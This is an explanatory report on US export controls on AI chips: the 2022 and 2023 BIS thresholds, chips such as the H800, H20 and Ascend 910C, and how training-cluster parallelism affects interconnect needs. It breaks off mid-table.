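# Building large AI training clusters from chips below export-control limits

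## Chips, clusters and limits set chip by chip

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, wants to keep Chinese developers from training the most capable AI models, which it regards as militarily useful. BIS decides which chips need an export licence by the performance of each chip, chiefly how much arithmetic it can do per second and, until October 2023, how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in its guide to the 2023 rules that chips on the same circuit board are counted together, so a manufacturer cannot get several weak chips past the limit by mounting them on one board. The licence thresholds do not add up the boards in a data centre.

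Developers train large models on clusters, in which thousands of chips work on the same model at once, so a buyer who cannot get the best chips can try to compensate by using more of the permitted ones. CSET suggests that officials may have had this substitution in mind in 2023, when they extended the controls to some lower-performing data-centre chips. How well it works is mostly a matter of engineering and depends on a few quantities.

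### What the chips do in training

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. To train it, a developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, and an accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for it. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, calls its Ascend accelerators neural-network processing units (NPUs).

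The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s), and current accelerators run at hundreds or thousands of teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to trace the error back through the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which fits the rule closely. Training on ten trillion tokens, a realistic amount of text for a model of that size, would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a peak speed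 of 989 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training, so a single H100 running constantly at that speed would need about 780 years.

Memory is the other reason for using many chips. At two bytes each, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so storing the weights alone takes more than ten H100s. Training needs several times that space for the running totals that guide each update. Developers therefore have to split the model across chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another throughout the run.

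The amount of arithmetic also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than the Llama model, but it is a mixture of experts (MoE), so each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks and uses about 37 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it requires 250 billion FLOP per token, roughly a tenth of Llama's figure.

### Peak speed and what keeps a chip below it

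Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked on every tick of the clock. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, but this assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training uses full ("dense") matrices, for which the peak is half as large, about 989 teraFLOP/s. The export rules score a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its dense peak in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* halved the dense figure again and got a TPP of 7,912 for the H100, when the correct value is about 15,800.

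Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its own memory, 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for Ascend chips, divides the H100's arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth and finds that the chip must do about 295 operations on every byte it fetches, or its arithmetic units will wait for data. Training usually meets this threshold because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight it fetches many times. Text generation often doesn't, because the model produces one token at a time and must reread its weights at every step. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe training as typically limited by arithmetic and text generation as often limited by memory bandwidth. A chip with slow arithmetic but high memory bandwidth can therefore be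 poor for training and still good for serving users.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In most clusters, it is much higher within a server than between servers. A typical server holds eight accelerators, joined directly by scale-up links such as Nvidia's NVLink. A scale-out network of network cards, cables and switches connects the servers, usually using the InfiniBand or Ethernet standard. An H100's NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second each way, or 900 counting both directions. A common arrangement gives each chip its own network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes per second each way, a ninth of the NVLink rate.

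An H100 can send a gigabyte of data to a neighbour in the same server in about 2 milliseconds, while sending it to another server takes 20. In those 20 milliseconds the chip could do nearly 20 trillion operations. It can do some of them while it sends the data, if the software schedules useful work for that time. Much of the skill in running a cluster is in arranging this overlap and keeping the heaviest traffic on the fast links. Builders have also extended the fast links to more chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs on shared NVLink in one rack, and Huawei joins 384 Ascend chips into what it calls a supernode.

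Utilisation, which engineers often call model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own computation. It falls when chips wait for memory or for each other, when training restarts after a breakdown, and when software is badly tuned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, wrote in 2026 that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale communication takes up more of the time and the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Chip data sheets do not list utilisation, which varies for the same chip with the model, the software, the network and the size of the cluster.

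### How many chips a training run needs

These quantities fit into one equation:

**chips needed = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × time)**

The Llama-sized run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 8,000 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A model that uses as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3, trained on the same ten trillion tokens, would need about 800. Doubling the time allowed halves the number of chips in either case.

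Export limits restrict peak speed, or the link speeds that help determine utilisation. A developer with weaker chips can compensate by buying more of them, training for longer, raising utilisation through better software, or designing a model that needs less arithmetic. However, the terms in the equation are not independent. Adding chips tends to lower utilisation, so each additional chip contributes less than the one before.

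### Where the weaker chips fall short

Nvidia has built two kinds of chip for the Chinese market, bandwidth-limited chips and slower chips. The A800 and H800, made to fit the 2022 rules, are bandwidth-limited, with the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but slower scale-up links. Zhao and colleagues, whose company trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, report that the H800 has 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 also does less 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. When BIS dropped the test of link speed in 2023 and judged chips by arithmetic performance, Nvidia turned to the H20, a slower chip with fast links and plenty of memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic performance.

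Huawei's Ascend 910C is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, but no American rule set its specifications. Its TPP of about 12,000 is well above the level at which an American company would need a licence to sell such a chip in China, but Huawei sells it at home and needs none. American controls instead affect the chip's manufacture, mainly how many chips Huawei can get made and how advanced a manufacturing process it can use. CSET notes that a Chinese firm needs a licence to send the design of a controlled chip to a foreign factory if it used American design software, as chip designers generally do. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe the 910C as designed entirely in China but heavily dependent on foreign production for its processors and memory.

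| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 760–780 | 3.2 | 700–800 |
| Nvidia GPU in the GB200 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

The figures are not all equally solid. Those for the H100 are Nvidia's own, and those for the GB200 follow from Nvidia's totals for a rack of 72 GPUs. For the H800, *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, gives the memory and link speeds of the machines it used. The H800's arithmetic can be worked out from Zuo and colleagues, who rate several systems by output per unit of peak speed: their numbers imply the same 8-bit peak for the H800 as for the H100. The H20 row is the weakest. It rests on specifications that Tom's Hardware printed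 while the chip was still a rumour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* does offer a check on the arithmetic, since it credits the H200 with over six times the H20's processing power, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. (The US government has since approved sales of the H200 to China.)

Several sources roughly agree on the 910C's computing speed and memory bandwidth. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at Huawei's annual conference, put a system of 384 chips at up to 300 petaFLOP/s, or about 780 teraFLOP/s per chip. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 378.9 teraFLOP/s for each of the chip's two dies, or 758 in total. It also lists 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per die, and *AMLA* (2025) gives the same total of 3.2 terabytes per second for the chip. The link speed is less certain. Xu said that the next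 Ascend chip's 2 terabytes per second would be 2.5 times the 910C's figure, which implies 800 gigabytes per second for the 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2,800 gigabits per second one way, or 700 gigabytes per second in both directions combined.

The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and needs only 37 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it falls much less short of the H100 in serving users than in training. The 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's arithmetic throughput and five times the H20's, but less than a third of that of the GPU in the GB200. Newer Ascend chips don't always have higher arithmetic throughput. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has about half the H100's 8-bit throughput, which is below the 910C's 8-bit peak.

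The table omits the scale-out network because its speed hardly varies between chips. DeepSeek gave each H800 a 400-gigabit network card, Tom's Hardware lists the same speed for the 910C, and SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm where Patel works, lists it for the GPU in the GB200. Nvidia slowed the H800's links inside the server but left the network speed unchanged, so those links are four times as fast as the network instead of nine times.

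### Failure or extra cost

For two chips set to the same training run with the same deadline, compute and time cancel out of the equation. What remains is

**weaker chips needed per stronger chip = (ratio of peak speeds) × (ratio of utilisations)**

with the stronger chip on top in both ratios. For the H800 against the H100 the ratio of peak speeds is one, so the whole penalty lies in utilisation. If slower links pulled utilisation down from 40 per cent to 36, the buyer would need 11 per cent more chips. For the H20 the ratio of peak speeds is 6.7 before any loss of utilisation, and the run that took 8,000 H100s would take about 53,000 H20s. With the 910C it would take a little over 10,000, if Huawei's chips and software could hold the same 40 per cent, which Epoch AI's judgement of that software gives reason to doubt. The GPU in the GB200 would do it with about 3,100.

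Substituting a larger number of weaker chips would fail if utilisation fell as fast as the cluster grew. If doubling the number of chips halved the useful work each one did, the run would finish no sooner, and adding chips beyond that point would not help meet the deadline. Substitution would also fail if the buyer could not obtain enough chips or the electricity to run them. Otherwise, the weaker chips can do the job at a higher price. For a given model and deadline, the questions are whether any number of weaker chips can finish the run in time and, if so, how many times more chips, power and money that takes.

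## Why the 2023 rules stopped counting interconnect speed

The H800 and the H20 are weak in opposite ways because BIS changed its view of what makes a chip useful in a cluster.

### The two-part test of October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that need a licence for some destinations. The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its arithmetic score, an earlier version of TPP, had to be 4,800 or more. The chip also had to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, summed over all its inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, the chip's working memory. BIS reviewed most applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, so the entry worked much like a ban.

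BIS took both figures from the manufacturer's own specifications, using the highest rate claimed in a manual or brochure. It noted that 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits would reach the 4,800 threshold. The transfer rate counted both directions. The condition also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not limit fast links in software and export the chip as a slow one.

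The limits fit Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip before the H100, very closely. The A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the arithmetic limit. Its NVLink bandwidth is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the link limit.

Pairing the two conditions made sense because a large training run needs chips that compute quickly and pass results to one another quickly. A chip that does both is probably a data-centre accelerator. Either measure alone would also cover other products. Some high-end gaming cards score above 4,800, but gamers use them one at a time and most have no fast links to other cards. The chips inside large network switches move data very fast but do little arithmetic. When a commenter asked about routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it had not meant the controls to reach telecommunications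 equipment. A link condition also suited the 2022 rule's restrictions on supplies for Chinese supercomputers, since a supercomputer is a cluster.

Pairing a limit on interconnect speed with one on arithmetic speed works only if chips with slow links are poorly suited to clusters, however fast their arithmetic. The A800 and H800 tested that assumption.

### How slower links took the A800 and H800 out of the test

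The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid them by making a chip that failed one, and it had an incentive to choose the one that mattered least to its customers. Nvidia chose to limit interconnect speed, giving both the A800 and the H800 only 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink. The connection to the server's main processor also counted towards the total, but it added only 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800, so both chips stayed under the limit.

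For the H100 it was an easy choice. Getting below 4,800 would have meant giving up about 70 per cent of the chip's arithmetic, while getting below 600 gigabytes per second cost none. The 2022 test in fact had no ceiling on arithmetic for a chip with slow enough links, so Nvidia could have exported something ten times as fast as the H100 without a licence under 3A090. (The test was just as easy to escape from the other side in the A100's case, where a 4 per cent trim in arithmetic would have been enough with the links left alone.)

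The H800's slower interconnect reduces training performance less when software can overlap more of the communication with computing. DeepSeek relied on this overlap when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but BIS had already dropped the interconnect speed test by then, so it must have based its decision on other evidence.

### What BIS changed in October 2023

BIS reviewed the 2022 controls over the following year, using open-source reporting, public comments and information from the intelligence agencies. In its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips not covered by the controls that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. BIS did not name the chips or give any measurements there, but the A800 and H800 are the obvious candidates.

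In 2023, BIS stopped counting link speed, so an arithmetic score of 4,800 was enough to put a data-centre chip under the licence requirement. This brought in the A800 and H800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which relates a chip's arithmetic score to the area of its silicon. Under the 2022 test, any chip scoring less than 4,800 had been exempt, however fast its links were, and BIS wanted to keep buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal a restricted one.

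A limit on peak arithmetic speed is harder for buyers to work around than a limit on link speed, which is a good engineering reason to make arithmetic the main test. Slow links lower a cluster's utilisation, but programmers can recover some of the loss by reducing or rescheduling the traffic. They cannot make a chip exceed its peak speed, so the buyer would need more chips to make up for a lower limit. BIS did not spell out this argument, but it fits the finding that chips with slower links were nearly as good for training.

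One passage in the 2023 rule seems to contradict this. In response to a commenter who asked how to calculate the transfer rate (Topic 21), BIS said that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. But the parameter does not appear in the final 3A090. Both paragraphs of the entry set thresholds only for arithmetic and density, and the four technical notes beneath them define those two quantities without mentioning links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the new rules, lists the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" among the changes. The reply looks like a drafting error, and the control text, not the reply, binds exporters.

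A neighbouring entry, 3A991.p, still uses a transfer rate and covers chips with 150 gigabytes per second or more. It carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to destinations such as Iran and North Korea and do not by themselves create a licence requirement for China.

The old condition on link speed had kept gaming cards out of the controls. BIS replaced it with a test of whether a chip's maker designs or markets it for data centres. A chip for which the maker does neither is outside 3A090 if it scores below 4,800. If such a chip scores higher, the exporter can still send it to China after notifying BIS, which expected this requirement to affect only a small number of high-end gaming chips.

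### The new thresholds

The 2023 rule, in force from 17 November of that year, expresses arithmetic as TPP. BIS defines this as

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of two is there because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is that of the largest number going into the multiplication. The 2022 wording had referred to any input or output, which left some doubt about a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and writes a 32-bit result. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

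The second measure is

**performance density = TPP / applicable die area**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and the rules measure its area in square millimetres. Only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced manufacturing processes, count toward this area. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

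For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notify | Licence |
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |

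The cells marked "Licence" fall under paragraph 3A090.a, which covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more if the density is at least 5.92. The cells marked "Notify" fall under 3A090.b, which covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The cells marked "Free" fall outside 3A090, but other controls, such as those on military users, still apply.

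For a chip under 3A090.b, the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and officials have 25 days to decide whether the sale can proceed without a licence. BIS described these chips as less powerful but still good enough for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". It evidently accepted that a buyer with enough money could compensate for weaker chips by using more of them.

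### Classifying the H800, the H20 and a small chip

The H800 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, so it needs a licence regardless of its interconnect speed or die area. The A800 also needs one, but its TPP of 4,992, the same as the A100's, is only just above the limit.

The H20 does 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia makes it from the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its density is about 2.9. At that TPP, chips require notification only if their density is at least 3.2, so the H20 doesn't require it. It would have if its TPP had reached 2,400, where the density threshold falls to 1.6. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below the TPP threshold and 9 per cent below the density threshold, which leaves little doubt that Nvidia designed it around them.

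A chip with a TPP of 1,500 would fall outside 3A090 at any performance density, because both paragraphs of the rule start at 1,600. If it matched the H100's density of about 19, its die would measure only 77 square millimetres.

The next table sets these results beside those of the 2022 test. It includes one more imaginary chip, a quarter of an H100.

| Data-centre chip | TPP | Density | Scale-up bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
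|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| Quarter of an H100 | 3,960 | 19 | Any | Free | Licence |
| Small chip | 1,500 | 19 | Any | Free | Free |

### What performance density limits

BIS added the density measure with chips like the quarter-H100 in mind. Suppose Nvidia had divided the H100's design into four equal chips of about 204 square millimetres each. Under the 2022 test it could have sold all four to China with the fastest links it could build, and together they would have matched an H100 on roughly the same amount of silicon. But dividing a die does not change its density, so under the 2023 test each quarter still scores 19 and needs a licence. To sell a chip with a quarter's TPP freely, Nvidia would have to make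 it about 2,500 square millimetres, three times the area of the H100 die.

A manufacturer can stay within the rule by using more silicon than a chip's performance requires. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is exempt only if its performance density is below 3.2, about half that of the A100 and a sixth of the H100's. To match one H100's peak arithmetic with such chips, a buyer needs at least 4,900 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 814 in the H100 itself. Matching it with H20s takes 6.7 chips, each with a full-sized die. The customer or the manufacturer has to pay for the extra area, and each H20 uses factory capacity that could have produced an H100.

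This penalty disappears below 1,600. Ten or eleven of the hypothetical small chips would equal an H100 in peak arithmetic with no extra silicon, and 3A090 does not limit the speed of their links. This gap in the rules would be awkward to exploit, though, because chips on the same board count together, so each would need its own board, memory and connections. Matching the 8,000 H100s of the Llama-sized run would take about 84,000 of them, before any loss of utilisation.

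The thresholds also don't limit quantity, so a buyer can order 50,000 H20s as freely as one. The density threshold makes each unit of computation more expensive but doesn't limit the total.

When BIS dropped link speed, its 2023 thresholds also ignored the H20's high link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, which is useful when many chips are used together. The H20 has about 6 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth for every teraFLOP/s of arithmetic, compared with 0.9 on the H100 and 0.4 on the H800. A rule with a lower arithmetic limit for chips with fast links would have covered the H20 from the start.

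### Bandwidth returns as a criterion

In April 2025 the government went back to counting bandwidth. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April officials had told it to get a licence before exporting to China the H20 or any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They later said that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a passage of the filing quoted by TipRanks, a stock-research site. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered the MI308 from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. In August 2025 Fortune reported that by late July the administration was signalling that it might allow H20 sales after all.

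The licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in January 2026 limits memory bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips above the 3A090 thresholds still need a licence for China, but officials now review applications case by case, without presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The exporter must declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth and have an independent American laboratory check it, but no value rules a chip out. The total TPP of a product exported to China also may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. Read literally, this excludes a chip made only for China, as Nvidia's H800 was, because it has no American sales.

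BIS has used the new policy on a large scale. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records that list approvals for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as not yet shipped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS introduced a licence requirement the same month for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. As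 of late 2026, BIS can still license chips with the H100's full arithmetic performance and fast links for China.

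## What chips send one another during training

The H800's scale-up links run at less than half the speed of the H100's. How much that slows training depends on how the developer divides the model among the chips, because some divisions produce far more traffic than others.

A large language model is a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer takes in one vector of numbers per token, multiplies it by several weight matrices and passes on a new vector of the same length. That length is the model's width, and the numbers in the vectors are its activations. Each training step ends with one adjustment of the parameters. First, the chips run a batch of tokens, often several million, through the layers from first to last (the forward pass). They then work back from last to first (the backward pass) to compute the gradient, which shows how each parameter should change.

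In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) describe four ways of splitting this work and derive how much data each one moves. They argue that there are no others, because chips must either share a single matrix multiplication or work on different matrices. Chips can share a multiplication only by dividing up the tokens or the matrix, and different matrices belong either to different layers or to different experts.

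Large runs combine several of these methods. The examples below train a model of about 64 billion parameters, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, on 4,096 H100s. The developer keeps 64 copies of the model, each spread across eight servers of eight chips. Each server holds ten layers, and its chips split the matrices of those layers among themselves. All values take two bytes, and the chips run at half the H100's peak speed, or about 495 teraFLOP/s.

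### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the batch. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, each of the 64 copies gets about 65,000. The copies must all make the same adjustment to stay identical, so once per step the chips must add up the gradients from every copy and send each copy the total.

In an all-reduce, N chips each hold one number and all of them need the sum. Before the first chip can have the sum, the other N − 1 numbers must reach it, singly or in running totals, which takes at least N − 1 messages. Each of the other N − 1 chips must then receive at least one more message to get the result. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages in all, or 2(N − 1)/N per chip, which is 1.75 for eight chips and nearly two for a large group.

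Real systems can reach this minimum. Each chip takes charge of one part of a long list of numbers, adds up everyone's values for that part, and sends the totals to the rest. (Switches that do the addition themselves can roughly halve what each chip has to receive.)

Each copy therefore receives about two values per parameter per step, while doing six operations per parameter for every token it processes. Let w be the bytes per value, F the arithmetic speed actually achieved, B the link speed each way, and T the number of tokens per copy per step. The number of parameters cancels, which leaves

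**communication time / compute time = wF / (3TB)**

Spreading a copy of the model over many chips does not change the ratio of communication to computing, because each chip handles the same fraction of the gradients as of the arithmetic. Gradients usually travel over the scale-out network at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. At that speed, communication would take as long as computing if each copy had 6,600 tokens, but takes 10 per cent as long with 65,000. Doubling the tokens per copy would halve that percentage.

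A developer can't keep enlarging the batch, though. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the gradient estimate is already so precise that extra tokens barely improve it. If the developer adds copies without enlarging the batch, T falls and the traffic takes up a larger share of the time.

Much of the 10 per cent also disappears in practice, because the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first and the chips can send those while they work on the earlier layers. Nvidia did not reduce the H800's network speed, so data parallelism between servers slows an H800 cluster no more than it slows an H100 cluster.

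### Tensor parallelism

In tensor parallelism, several chips share each weight matrix, and each multiplies the same tokens by its own slice. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which treats each token separately. The usual way of slicing leaves every chip with a partial sum at the end of each part. The chips need the full sum to continue, so they combine these with an all-reduce, and they perform another at the matching point of the backward pass. Each layer therefore requires four all-reduces, each on one vector per token.

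The arithmetic comes from the size of the matrices. In a standard layer of width h, attention has about 4h² weights and the feed-forward part 8h², or 12h² in all. At six operations per weight per token, that is 72h² operations, which N chips divide among them. Setting the two times against each other gives

**communication time / compute time = (N − 1)wF / (9hB)**

For N = 8 and h = 8,192, each chip receives 4 × 1.75 × 8,192 values per token per layer, or 114,688 bytes at two bytes per value. It does 9 × 8,192² operations (604 million) in 1.22 microseconds. An H100 receives the data at 450 gigabytes per second in 0.25 microseconds, or 21 per cent of the compute time. An H800 takes 0.57 microseconds at 200 gigabytes per second, or 47 per cent.

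These percentages depend on the assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified layer with two matrices, which needs only two all-reduces, and the same calculation then gives 16 and 35 per cent. Faster arithmetic raises the percentages because the chips finish computing sooner but the links take just as long to send the data. At the H100's full peak, the original figures would double to 42 and 94 per cent. The H20 has slower arithmetic and full-speed links, so its figure at half its own peak would be only about 3 per cent.

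The important difference from data parallelism is that the number of tokens does not appear in the formula. Gradients are the same size however many tokens go into them, but each additional token adds more activations to sum. A larger batch therefore doesn't reduce traffic relative to arithmetic, but a wider model does, because doubling the width doubles the traffic per token and quadruples the arithmetic.

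For large groups of chips it pays to slice the matrices in both directions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out how big each slice has to be for the links to keep up. They set the time for the slice's six multiplications against the time for its four all-reduces and get a minimum width of

**d = 4C / (3B)**

where C is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second and B the number of values received per second. Treating a server of eight H100s as one unit that talks to other servers over the network, they get 26,400. The feed-forward matrices in the example measure only 8,192 by 32,768, so no server could have a slice that wide in both directions. This is why developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the server, on the scale-up links that Nvidia slowed in the H800.

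### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each server in the example holds ten consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the server with the next ten. For each token, a stage sends the next one a 16-kilobyte vector in the forward pass and receives a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. The eight chips in a stage can each send an eighth of the vector over their own network cards, and the receiving chips reassemble it. The transfer then takes 0.08 microseconds per token, compared with 12 microseconds for the arithmetic in the ten layers, so it adds less than 1 per cent to the time even on the slow network.

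The real cost of pipelining is waiting. If the whole batch went through together, only one stage would be busy at a time and the other seven would be idle. Developers therefore cut each copy's tokens into m smaller pieces, or microbatches, and feed them in one after another. With S stages, the idle share is

**idle share = (S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)**

With eight pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, each chip is idle for about 18 per cent of the time. Splitting the tokens into more, smaller microbatches would reduce this, but each chip must reread its weights from memory for every microbatch, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit if the microbatches are too small.

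Better remedies use some of the spare network capacity or memory. A developer can give each server five separate pairs of layers from different depths instead of one block of ten. Each microbatch then passes through every server five times, and the idle share drops to 4 per cent. Traffic rises roughly fivefold but still takes less than 4 per cent of compute time. In another schedule, chips postpone calculating the gradients of the weights until they would otherwise be idle. This works because earlier stages are waiting only for the gradients of the activations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that this can remove the idle time entirely, provided there are at least 2S − 1 microbatches (15 here) and about twice the memory that the interleaved schedule needs.

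### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by putting different experts on different chips. The model's router picks the experts for each token, and the token's vector is sent to the chips that hold them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each token uses one expert per layer and that its vector goes directly from there to the next layer's expert, so the chips exchange little data. They call this assumption optimistic. Most models send each token to several experts and combine the results, which requires sending much more data.

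A rough calculation shows what matters. Suppose the vector goes out to each chosen expert and comes back, in both the forward and the backward pass. That makes four transfers of h values per expert. An expert with two matrices and an inner width of f does 12hf operations per token, so

**communication time / compute time = wF / (3fB)**

The ratio of communication time to compute time depends on the width of each expert, not on the number of experts per token, because each additional expert adds traffic and arithmetic in the same proportion. For an inner width of 8,192, communication takes about 9 per cent of the experts' compute time on the H100's scale-up links, 20 per cent on the H800's and 80 per cent on the scale-out network. With experts a quarter as wide, communication over the scale-out network would take more than three times as long as the arithmetic. Models with many small experts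 therefore save much computation but put an unusually heavy load on the network, and the experts of a large model rarely fit in one server.

Uneven routing is a further problem because if many tokens go to the same expert, the chip that holds it becomes a bottleneck and the others wait. All the figures here are for tokens spread evenly across experts.

### What the slower link costs

The table shows the results for the example. The expert figures come from the separate calculation above. Each percentage is communication time as a share of compute time, before accounting for any overlap between the two.

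| Method | What the chips send | How often | Usual link | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of all parameters | Once per step | Scale-out | 10% | 10% |
| Tensor | Partial sums of activations | Four times per layer | Scale-up | 21% | 47% |
| Pipeline | One vector per token | At each stage boundary, both ways | Scale-out | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Expert | One vector per token and expert | Four times per expert layer | Scale-up | 9% | 20% |
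| Expert | The same | The same | Scale-out | 80% | 80% |

A cut in scale-up speed therefore mainly slows tensor parallelism, along with any expert parallelism that stays inside the server. If the chips did no computing while they communicated, tensor-parallel work would take 22 per cent longer on an H800 than on an H100 (1.47 units of time against 1.21). This slowdown is much smaller than the cut in link speed because even H800s spend most of their time computing.

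Developers can further reduce the time lost to communication by overlapping it with computation. This is harder with tensor parallelism than with data parallelism, because the next multiplication needs the result of the all-reduce. Software can work around this by splitting the tokens into two halves, so that the chips multiply one half while the links carry the other. With perfect overlap, the links limit a layer's speed only when communication takes longer than computation. For eight-way tensor parallelism at half of peak, this happens below a width of about 1,700 on the H100 and 3,800 on the H800. The example's width of 8,192 is well above both, so in principle the H800's slower links need not slow training.

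Overlap is never perfect, because moving data occupies some of the chip's circuits and memory bandwidth, and halving the pieces makes each multiplication slightly less efficient. The next table shows how much partial measures help.

| Arrangement | H100 communication | H800 communication | Extra time on the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
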